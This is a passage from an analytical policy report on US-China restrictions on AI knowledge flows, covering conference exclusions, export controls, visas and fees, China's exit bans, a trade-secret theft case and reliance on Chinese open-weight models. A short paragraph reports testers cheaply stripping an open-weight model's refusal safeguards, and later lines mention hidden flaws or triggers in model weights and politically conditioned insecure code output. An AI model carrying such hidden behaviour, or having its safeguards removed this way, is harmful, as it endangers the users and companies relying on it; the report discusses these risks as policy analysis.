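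The same scientist said CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive. This may be the most lasting effect, because even a brief and mistaken threat of exclusion gives Chinese institutions a reason to fund an alternative.

### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

NeurIPS set its paper deadline for 6 May, less than six weeks after the apology, and told authors the results on 24 September. It accepted 7,896 papers for the main track, according to *NeurIPS 2026*, an article from the cloud-computing company Nebius (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). That was 49 percent more than the 5,290 accepted in 2025. Sokolov and Kogan give no breakdown by country, so the change in Chinese submissions and acceptances remains unknown as the conference opens on 6 December.

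The 2026 total makes a mass boycott unlikely. If Chinese institutions produced 40 percent of the 2025 papers, or 2,116, which is close to their share of authors in the talent studies, and their output then halved, the rest of the world's would have had to grow by 115 percent to reach that total. A smaller effect is still quite possible. If Chinese papers rose by 20 percent and everyone else's by 69 percent, China's share would have dropped from 40 to 32 percent.

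An analyst could quickly settle most of this by repeating the count that Praas and colleagues made for the 2025 conference. ICLR, held in April 2026, is a useful baseline because its authors had submitted before the dispute. The South China Morning Post reported that mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the contributions from ICLR's top 50 institutions. That share leaves out smaller institutions, so the analyst would have to calculate the NeurIPS figure the same way.

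Submissions to another conference, IJCAI, give some reason to doubt that official disapproval keeps many papers away. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from its A list to its B list, and Chinese universities use those lists in promotions. IJCAI 2026 still received more than 4,000 submissions from China, over 60 percent of its total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the CCF's ratings, but it gives no Chinese total for the previous year and doesn't say whether authors knew of the downgrade when they submitted. Submitting to a downgraded conference also carries less political risk than defying a boycott.

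Chinese scientists still appear on the NeurIPS programme. Liu Tie-Yan, head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first scholar working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. But one prominent speaker is weak evidence of what thousands of students will choose, since they have more to lose from a paper that doesn't count.

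### Export control and its two exclusions

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control technology as well as goods, so emailing an unpublished design to another country can be an export. Two exclusions keep most academic research outside the regulations.

The exclusion for published information covers unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. A paper in a library, a talk at an open conference and code on a public website all qualify. So does a manuscript that an author sends to a journal or conference in the hope of publication. (Some encryption software has special rules.)

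The fundamental research exclusion protects work at an earlier stage. It covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent or check for its own confidential information, but not if the sponsor can veto the paper. A cautious sponsor that demands a right of approval can therefore accidentally bring a project under export control.

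A professor in Ohio who works with an engineer at Huawei needs a licence to send the company anything covered by the US Export Administration Regulations, because Huawei is on the Entity List.

| What the professor sends | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | No | It is public |
| A draft for a conference | No | The professor intends to publish it |
| Unreleased code that the university plans to sell | Yes | Nobody intends to publish it |
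| Confidential software that a chip company lent to the project | Yes | The exclusion covers the results of research, not restricted inputs |

The exclusions apply wherever the author works. An AI company can publish a training method that saves a rival millions of dollars, and the published method is then outside the regulations. If the company keeps the method secret, it may need a licence to share it with Huawei. Export controls therefore mainly protect secrets that companies already want to keep. The State Department's separate rules for weapons technology are stricter.

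Congress could narrow the exclusions, but courts might find that doing so violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because code can express ideas. The case concerned encryption rather than AI, and the government can still regulate code if it has good enough reasons. A licence requirement for publishing scientific papers would be much harder to defend than one for code.

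China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its restricted list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The IEEE, which publishes many of the leading engineering journals, made a mistake similar to that of NeurIPS, but with a different list. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE worried that showing an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei employee might count as an unlicensed export, so it told its editors not to let Huawei employees review or handle papers. Huawei's researchers could still submit their work.

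Chinese scientists protested when the instruction leaked. Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the CCF suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rule meant, learned that it didn't cover peer review, and lifted the restriction in early June, within days of the protests.

NeurIPS made the larger error, because its rule kept out authors as well as reviewers. In both cases a private American organisation restricted scientists whom the government had not told it to restrict. This is partly because an organisation can face heavy penalties for breaking sanctions but usually faces only complaints for excluding too many people. An agency that wants to restrict a few military laboratories without frightening everyone else should publish plain guidance for journals and conferences before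 it adds a major research employer to a list.

### Classification

Classification, the strictest tool, can stop publication altogether and limit the work to people with security clearance. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or has others produce for it. The order also bars the government from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A defence agency can classify an AI system it pays a company to build, but it can't simply classify a training method that the company developed with its own money.

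Two US laws are notable exceptions. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear-weapons information as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in private. No law does the same for AI research. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but AI companies could mostly avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

Even the nuclear rule has failed to stop publication. In 1979 the US government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article, based largely on public sources, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. AI methods would be even harder to suppress, because many more people can test them on their own computers.

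### Europe and Britain

European export rules also exempt public information, but they protect less unpublished work than American rules do. The EU's dual-use regulation exempts "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. The American exclusion also covers applied research. Much AI research aims to make a model do something better, so a European laboratory could have a weaker claim to an exemption than an American one doing identical work.

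The Netherlands tested that boundary with one of the bird-flu papers. The Dutch government insisted that Ron Fouchier, who worked in Rotterdam, get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013 that the work had a practical aim and needed a licence. An appeal court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without resolving whether the work needed a licence.

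Research security in the EU otherwise relies largely on advice. In May 2024 the member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that governments and universities assess the risks of each partnership without singling out a country. The EU has more control over its own funding, and has barred organisations established in China from the "innovation actions" in its Horizon Europe programme, which fund work close to a commercial product.

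The Dutch government has proposed a stricter measure, a law requiring background checks on researchers and some master's students with access to sensitive knowledge. It consulted the public on a draft in 2025 and expected to screen roughly 8,000 people a year. The checks would apply to people of all nationalities, which avoids the most obvious unfairness but means screening many people who pose no risk.

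Britain has a dedicated government team that advises universities. Ministers can also block the acquisition of sensitive assets, including intellectual property, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The first deal they prohibited, in July 2022, would have licensed vision-sensing technology, which lets a camera chip process images itself, from the University of Manchester to a Beijing company. The act applies when someone gains control over an asset, so a joint paper about the same chip would probably not have needed approval.

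## Restricting the movement of researchers

The British order that blocked the University of Manchester from licensing its camera technology did not prevent the inventors from taking jobs in Beijing. To control knowledge that people carry in their heads, a government has to control where they go or what they see. Entry rules keep foreigners away from knowledge a country has, and exit rules keep citizens from taking knowledge abroad. The United States relies on entry rules and on controls inside the workplace. China has long restricted the travel of people in sensitive state jobs, and in 2026 it reportedly extended those limits to AI staff at private companies.

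| Rule | Whom it affects | Knowledge it is meant to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| US student visa screening | Mainly Chinese graduate students with military links | What they would learn in American laboratories |
| US deemed-export licences | Foreign staff already in the country | Controlled technology that nobody has published |
| US $100,000 H-1B fee | Employers hiring from abroad | Almost none, as its main stated aim is to protect American workers |
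| China's travel approvals | Leading staff at AI and chip companies | What they know from their work |
| China's export-control exit bans | Citizens who break technology-transfer rules | Controlled technology |
| British and Dutch screening | Applicants for sensitive research | What they would learn in the laboratory |

### Student visas and deemed exports

A doctoral student spends years learning how a laboratory works, so American screening begins with the student visa. If an applicant plans to study something with military uses, the consular officer can hold the application and ask Washington for a security review. Officials can refuse a visa to anyone they reasonably believe is coming to violate export controls.

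A presidential proclamation of May 2020 added a broader ban on Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The government did not publish a list of the organisations, so applicants could not check whether the ban covered them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the ban would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

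Screening visa applicants for military links does little to stop future commercial rivals. When Yang Zhilin came to Carnegie Mellon, no consular interview could have revealed that he would return to China and found Moonshot AI. If the United States had turned him away, the university would have lost the research he did there.

Students also have to guess what the policy will be by the time they graduate. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and three months later President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The Department of Homeland Security has also decided to limit stays to four years for students of every nationality, as McKenzie reports in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* (2026). Most American doctorates take longer than that, so most doctoral students will have to apply for an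 extension before they finish.

After a researcher arrives, the deemed-export rule limits what an employer may show them. If an engineer at an American chip company explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, so the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the design there. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer from Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Green card holders are exempt.

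The fundamental research exclusion keeps most university work outside this rule. Export controls also cover advanced chip designs much more fully than AI training methods. However, the Commerce Department can extend them quickly, as it did to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Deemed-export licences are less wasteful than visa bans, because foreign researchers can still come and their colleagues can still learn from them. But an employee who has legally studied a design will remember much of it after moving to another country.

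### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition for an H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates in specialist jobs. His main stated reason was that employers were using the visa to hire foreigners for less than Americans would cost. The order also alleged that some abuses threatened national security, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. The fee makes it more expensive to bring foreign knowledge into the United States and does nothing to keep American knowledge from leaving.

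Guidance issued a month later limited the fee to people outside the United States. An employer therefore paid nothing extra to renew a visa or to hire a foreign student graduating from an American university. Universities had no general exemption, so they had to pay the fee for new H-1B recruits from abroad.

Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it under the president's power to restrict entry. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. The government could still charge the fee for several weeks while it appealed (University of Michigan International Center, *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated*, 2026). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling any longer (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*,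 2026).

Trump extended the fee for another year on 18 September, but on 30 September a California judge found that the agencies had broken the rules for making regulations. By late November the Department of Homeland Security had suspended the fee while the cases continued. A higher court could still reinstate it.

The administration has proposed a second fee under a different law. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap of 85,000 visas. Universities, non-profit research organisations and government laboratories are outside the cap and would not pay. However, the new fee would apply to people already in the country.

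| Hire | 2025 fee | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company hires a researcher living in Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| An AI company hires a foreign student graduating from an American university | No | Yes |
| An AI company hires a foreign researcher who has an H-1B at a university | No | Yes |
| An AI company hires an H-1B worker from another company | No | No |
| A university hires a researcher living in Beijing | Yes | No |

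The proposal would affect AI researchers much more directly, because so many of them come to the United States to study and then join a company. In the third row, the researcher usually comes under the cap when they leave the university, which triggers the fee. The employer would also take a risk, since the proposal includes no refund if officials refuse the petition and the new employee could soon leave for a competitor, Bo Cooper, an immigration lawyer, told McKenzie.

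By law, immigration fees may only recover the cost of running the system. The department argues that this cost includes immigration work at the departments of Labor, Justice and State. AIP calls that interpretation novel and expects opponents to challenge it in court.

### Early evidence on the fee

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery*, published in August 2026, simulates how employers would respond to the 2025 fee. The model starts from applications for the 2024 visa lottery and assumes an employer pays only when the hire is worth the extra cost. It estimates that the fee applied to about 60 percent of applications and that employers would pay for only 30 to 56 percent of those. The range is wide because nobody knows how much employers save by hiring H-1B workers instead of Americans.

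Based on the model, the 2025 fee appears not to have applied to most of the people who matter most to AI research. It covered 71 percent of applications for Indian nationals but 16 percent of those for Chinese nationals, most of whom were already in the country. Of the workers the fee covered, 1 percent had a doctorate, compared with 7.8 percent of those it exempted. These figures imply that about one in six applicants with a doctorate was subject to the fee. The 2026 proposal would cover all of them, since everyone in the lottery is subject to the cap.

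In the simulation, the fee reduces total applications by 27 to 42 percent. Actual applications fell by 38 percent, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to Munis (2026) in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*. The figures are close, but the model was not meant to forecast totals. The government also began favouring higher-paid workers in the lottery that year, which could have discouraged employers offering lower pay from applying. There were still enough applications to fill the cap, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*.

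Rich AI companies seem to have kept hiring. Bodley (2026) reported in *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* that PitchBook, a financial data company, examined the 30 most valuable American startups and found that some had hired more H-1B workers than before the fee. Munis found that OpenAI's certified applications more than tripled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 and that Anthropic's rose from about 10 to nearly 60. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, however, had steep declines.

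A leading laboratory can easily afford the $100,000 visa fee. Spread over six years, the usual limit for the visa, it comes to about $16,700 a year. That is 16 percent of the average salary of the workers who were subject to the fee, but less than 2 percent of the salary of a researcher paid $1 million.

But the figures don't show that these companies paid. A certified application is an early form about wages and working conditions, and employers also file it for staff renewing a visa or changing jobs. Employers can't file it more than six months before the job begins, and new visas under the cap start in October, so the first quarter's figures should include very few applications for those visas. By 15 February 2026 only 85 employers had paid the fee, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. Maxine Bayley, an immigration lawyer, told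 Bodley that none of her clients had paid and that they were hiring H-1B workers from other companies instead.

If OpenAI hires a foreign engineer from Amazon, OpenAI's count goes up, but the number of foreign engineers in the United States stays the same. The leading startups were also growing fast and might have hired more people without the fee. PitchBook's finding is therefore good evidence that the best-funded companies could still recruit, but it doesn't reliably show how many researchers the country lost.

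The declines at the largest companies are equally hard to interpret. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of applications for new H-1B hires at five of these companies were for AI-related occupations. But about 60 percent were for software developers, many of whom probably do no AI research. Counting researchers by name, as the talent studies do, would be more useful.

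### China's controls on leaving

China's attempt to keep AI expertise at home was most visible in the case of Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. At launch, Manus's AI agent ran on other companies' models, so much of the company's value lay in its engineers' skill at getting those models to complete long tasks.

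In March 2026 the press reported that China had barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese body that advises on export controls. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, as InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports. Undoing the sale would return the shares, but Meta's staff could keep whatever they had already learned from Manus's engineers.

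*愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, cites a Bloomberg report from May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies.

The State Council, China's cabinet, then published new rules on entry and exit on 31 July, which took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, ministries may bar a citizen from leaving the country for breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article limits bans for other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text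 and a translation.

On 28 September Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that some spouses and children of AI and chip executives now needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The restrictions they described go well beyond the published rules.

| | Article 4 | Bloomberg's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Citizens who have broken technology-transfer rules | Prominent founders, executives and AI specialists |
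| What happens | A ban on leaving | Approval before each trip |
| Families | Not mentioned | Some spouses and children need approval |
| How people find out | Written notice with reasons, unless security or a criminal case prevents it | Officials tell them |
| How long it lasts | No limit stated | Unknown |

黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that the sources did not describe a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every family. The sources expected the government to extend the restrictions to more people over time. When 吳 wrote on 1 October, the government had not publicly confirmed the family rule. Several news sites repeated the story, but they were summarising Bloomberg, so their reports do not make it more certain.

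Some press accounts also made Article 4 sound broader than it is. In the Chinese text, it covers only people who break the rules and may endanger national security, but Asia Times wrote that it covers people who break the rules "or those who may endanger" national security. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the article as requiring both conditions in their commentary *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, and add that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify a ban.

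In practice this protects people less than it seems. An older law already lets ministries stop any citizen from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if that person has broken no rule. The government may be using that law for the reported travel approvals, or it may be working through employers. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, point out that an employer's approval of travel or holding of a passport is legally separate from a ban enforced at the border. An engineer whose employer refuses a trip might have no official decision to challenge.

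Even under Article 4, the authorities can withhold their reasons by citing national security. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases.

### Recruiting abroad while restricting travel

China is also trying to attract foreign scientists. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. National and local talent programmes offer money, laboratories and housing to researchers who move from abroad. So far the results in AI are modest, since almost all the leading researchers in China took their first degrees there.

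Exit controls could make that recruitment harder. Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, but CISTEC notes that China can also stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case, which could include a breach of export controls. A foreign scientist might reasonably seek legal advice before joining a laboratory that works on controlled technology. Chinese researchers abroad have more reason to hesitate, because they and their families could lose the freedom to travel if they return and are promoted.

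The effect of an exit ban on China's supply of researchers depends on how many people change their plans. Suppose 20 leading researchers leave China each year and 60 return. A ban that stops all 20 departures will still leave China with fewer researchers than it would have had without the ban if it deters more than 20 of the 60 from returning. Some younger researchers may also leave before they become important enough to need permission. InternetUA's summary of the Bloomberg report warns that people with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving.

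These numbers are hypothetical, and Beijing may care more about keeping a few particular people than about the total. A founder who knows why a company's last three training runs failed could be worth more to a rival than 20 recent graduates. Exit controls are best suited to keeping a few such people, but they can't take back methods the company has already published.

### Screening in Britain and the Netherlands

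Britain screens some foreign students and researchers before they begin sensitive research. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which started in 2007, many foreign postgraduates in science, engineering and computing need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. The government extended the scheme to visiting and employed researchers in 2021. Applicants describe the project they will work on and must apply again if it changes substantially. Officials can therefore refuse someone for a project on missile guidance but approve the same person for one on medical imaging.

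Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other partners are exempt. *The Guardian* reported that refusals rose from 128 in 2020 to 1,104 in 2022. Part of the increase must come from the extension to researchers, and the total doesn't show how many of the people refused would have misused what they learned.

The proposed Dutch law would apply to every nationality. A narrower rule was rejected in 2012, when the Dutch Supreme Court held that the government had unlawfully discriminated against people of Iranian origin by restricting their access to certain nuclear facilities and courses. Checking everyone takes many trained staff, and if they fall behind, a laboratory may lose a good candidate to a country that decides sooner.

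Both systems assess people before they have seen the sensitive work. They can detect a current post at a military laboratory or an applicant who lies about a project, but not a decision somebody makes three years later.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, the software that runs them and the system that links thousands of the chips into one supercomputer. He pasted the material into a notes application on his company laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

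During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and improving Google's technology. He also applied to a Shanghai talent programme. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work in the United States.

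Google noticed further uploads the same month and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. It then searched his network history and found the earlier copying. FBI agents searched his home in January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

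A visa check would probably not have prevented the theft, because he joined Google three years before he began copying the files. The H-1B fee would only have made him more expensive to hire. A deemed-export licence, if his job had required one, would have allowed him to see the technology. Even an exit ban would not have protected the files, because he could have shared them from California.

The most useful rule would have been an internal Google policy that blocked uploads of confidential documents to personal accounts, or at least triggered an immediate investigation. The defendant's lawyers argued at trial that Google had shared the documents too widely among its staff for them to count as trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but giving fewer people access is another precaution, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend it in the early levels of their security plan for AI companies.

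One case can't show how most secrets leak. Prosecutors can more easily prove that someone copied files than that someone remembered a useful training setting, so court records will overrepresent cases like Ding's. Internal controls would do little against an employee who copies nothing but tells a new employer what works.

### Security, rights and lost know-how

Stopping an experienced person from moving is one of the few ways to protect tacit knowledge, but it is also the one that harms people most. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit that right by law when national security makes it necessary. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. There is no equivalent right to enter a foreign country, so a refused American visa and a Chinese exit ban are not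 morally equal, even if both keep the same engineer in Beijing.

A visa refusal can still be seriously unfair. An applicant may lose a career opportunity because of a former university or a mistaken match with someone else's name, and may never learn why. After the China Initiative, many scientists have reason to doubt that officials will judge them individually. A fair system would at least tell people which affiliations matter and let them correct errors before they lose the job or university place.

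Extending controls to researchers' families is much harder to defend. A spouse who has never worked in AI has no secrets to take abroad, and the restriction works by giving the researcher a reason to return. If Bloomberg's sources are right, China is limiting the rights of people who may have no dangerous knowledge and no plan to leave.

These restrictions also block knowledge in both directions. When a DeepSeek engineer can't attend a conference, the engineer and American colleagues can't learn from each other there. An American laboratory that can't hire a Chinese graduate keeps its knowledge from the graduate, but it also loses what the graduate could have taught. A country that is ahead in a narrow technology may still gain from such a restriction. In AI, where researchers in both countries regularly build on each other's work, a broad restriction is much more likely to harm the country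 that imposes it.

When a secret would give a rival a real military advantage, a government has a good case for vetting the people who work on it and limiting who sees the work. The $100,000 fee and the travel rule for whole families are much less precise. If an exit restriction is justified at all, it should end when the secret loses its value, but Article 4 has no such limit. Even a long delay may not stop a gifted person's knowledge from being useful to a rival. The United States kept Qian Xuesen from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and he still built China's missile programme.

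## Restricting data transfers and the copying of models

An engineer who can't get permission to leave Beijing can still send a dataset or a trained model abroad in minutes. Governments have detailed rules for exporting personal data, but they can do little to control a model that someone has already published, and even less to stop a rival from learning from a model's answers.

### Personal data

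The main American rule, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), restricts deals that would give "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a university guide for researchers, lists the countries as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule took effect in April 2025, and full enforcement began that July. Unlike the deemed-export rule, it doesn't normally treat a Chinese engineer living in California as foreign.

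China regulates exports of personal information to every country. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), must approve the largest transfers after a security assessment. For smaller ones, an exporter can file a standard contract with the regulator or get a certificate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to transfers of personal data of any size. Data can go freely to countries whose protections the European Commission considers adequate. For other countries, the exporter usually needs standard contract clauses and must check that local law won't undermine them.

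| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Six countries of concern | All | All outside the European Economic Area |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people in 12 months | Security assessment from 10,000 people in a calendar year, contract or certificate below that | One person |
| Other thresholds | More than 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and similar identifiers, 10,000 for financial data | 1 million people for ordinary personal information, any amount of officially designated "important data" | None |
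| Records with codes instead of names | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fully anonymous records | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose a hospital group has chest scans and diagnoses for 12,000 patients, with codes in place of names. An AI company abroad offers to buy a copy to train a diagnostic model.

| What the group sells | American patients, buyer in Beijing | Chinese patients, buyer in Boston | German patients, buyer in Beijing |
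|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 records | Prohibited | Security assessment | Contract clauses and a check of Chinese law |
| 8,000 records | Outside the rule | Standard contract or certificate | The same |
| 8,000 records, 600 of them with genomes | Prohibited | A separate review of genetic data | The same |

The American group could still hire the Beijing company to label the 12,000 scans if its security measures kept the company from seeing identifiable data. It could not do so if the data included more than 100 genomes. The rule generally does not cover unpaid research partnerships, and it exempts federally funded research. If the German group sold to Boston instead, it would need no contract clauses as long as the buyer had joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission considers adequate. In all three cases, other privacy laws still apply.

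Removing every identifying detail would exempt the Chinese and German groups from these rules, but not the American one. The Justice Department worries that a foreign government could identify people by combining several anonymous datasets. That concern is reasonable for location data or genomes, but the Chinese government seems unlikely to gain much from 12,000 anonymous chest scans beyond a better diagnostic model.

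A company can also break these laws without sending a file. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. The American rule also covers some models. In one of its examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health records in its training data, so selling access to it in China can count as selling the records. The rule doesn't stop a company from exporting a model that has learned to read medical scans but can't reproduce them.

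### What an open-weight release gives away

Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets most of what the model can do without knowing how Moonshot trained it. They can also train it further for a small fraction of what it cost to build, as Cursor did. The files show the model's design, and the technical report explains some of the methods, such as the QK-Clip procedure that kept training stable. Moonshot did not share its data or most of its practical experience. A company can therefore build a good product on K2.5 without being able to make a replacement for the model.

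Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation.

Safeguards are also easy to remove from a downloaded model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a test on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company that operates abroad as Z.ai. For an estimated $4,400, testers reduced the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

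To trace a later model back to its base, an analyst can start with what the developer discloses, since pages on Hugging Face often name the base model. If both sets of weights are public, the analyst can also compare them directly. Treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers, *w* and *v*, and calculate

$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Further training usually changes each of a model's weights only slightly, so a model and its descendant score close to 1. Two models that started from different random weights score close to 0, even if they share a design. Outsiders can't run this test on Composer 2 because Cursor doesn't publish the model's weights.

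### American companies on Chinese models

American and Chinese developers build on each other's models. Chinese researchers have relied heavily on Meta's Llama, and prominent American companies now base products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

The fullest account of the American side comes from the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), who published a report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Three companies gave them documents and briefings:

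- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi.
- DoorDash, the food-delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Payment records and trade statistics would therefore not show this dependence on Chinese AI.

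The chairs also found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model site. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an engineer may download ten models just to test them and a single copy may serve millions of customers. But Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

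The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

DoorDash's evidence supports only part of the comparison with Huawei. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. To replace Huawei's radios, carriers had to buy new equipment and send crews to install it. A company that swaps one downloaded model for another mainly has to test and adjust its software. The chairs are probably right that Chinese models are harder to trace than Huawei's radios, but most should be much cheaper to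 replace.

The committees accept that hosting Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The weights could still contain a hidden flaw. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The stronger worry is losing access to future models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage. A cut-off would leave Airbnb with a working copy of Qwen that slowly fell behind its competitors' models. This would be more than a nuisance because there are currently few good American substitutes. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the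 ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Four of them bear directly on dependence:

| Recommendation | What it would achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Develop American open-weight models | Gives companies a substitute | Somebody has to pay for models that users get free |
| Set a standard for recording where models come from, with an AI bill of materials | Shows who depends on what | Companies may not know what their suppliers use |
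| Test Chinese models systematically | Finds some flaws before they cause harm | Ordinary tests can miss a hidden trigger |
| Bar them from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure | Protects the most sensitive uses | Contractors may have to replace tools that pose little risk |

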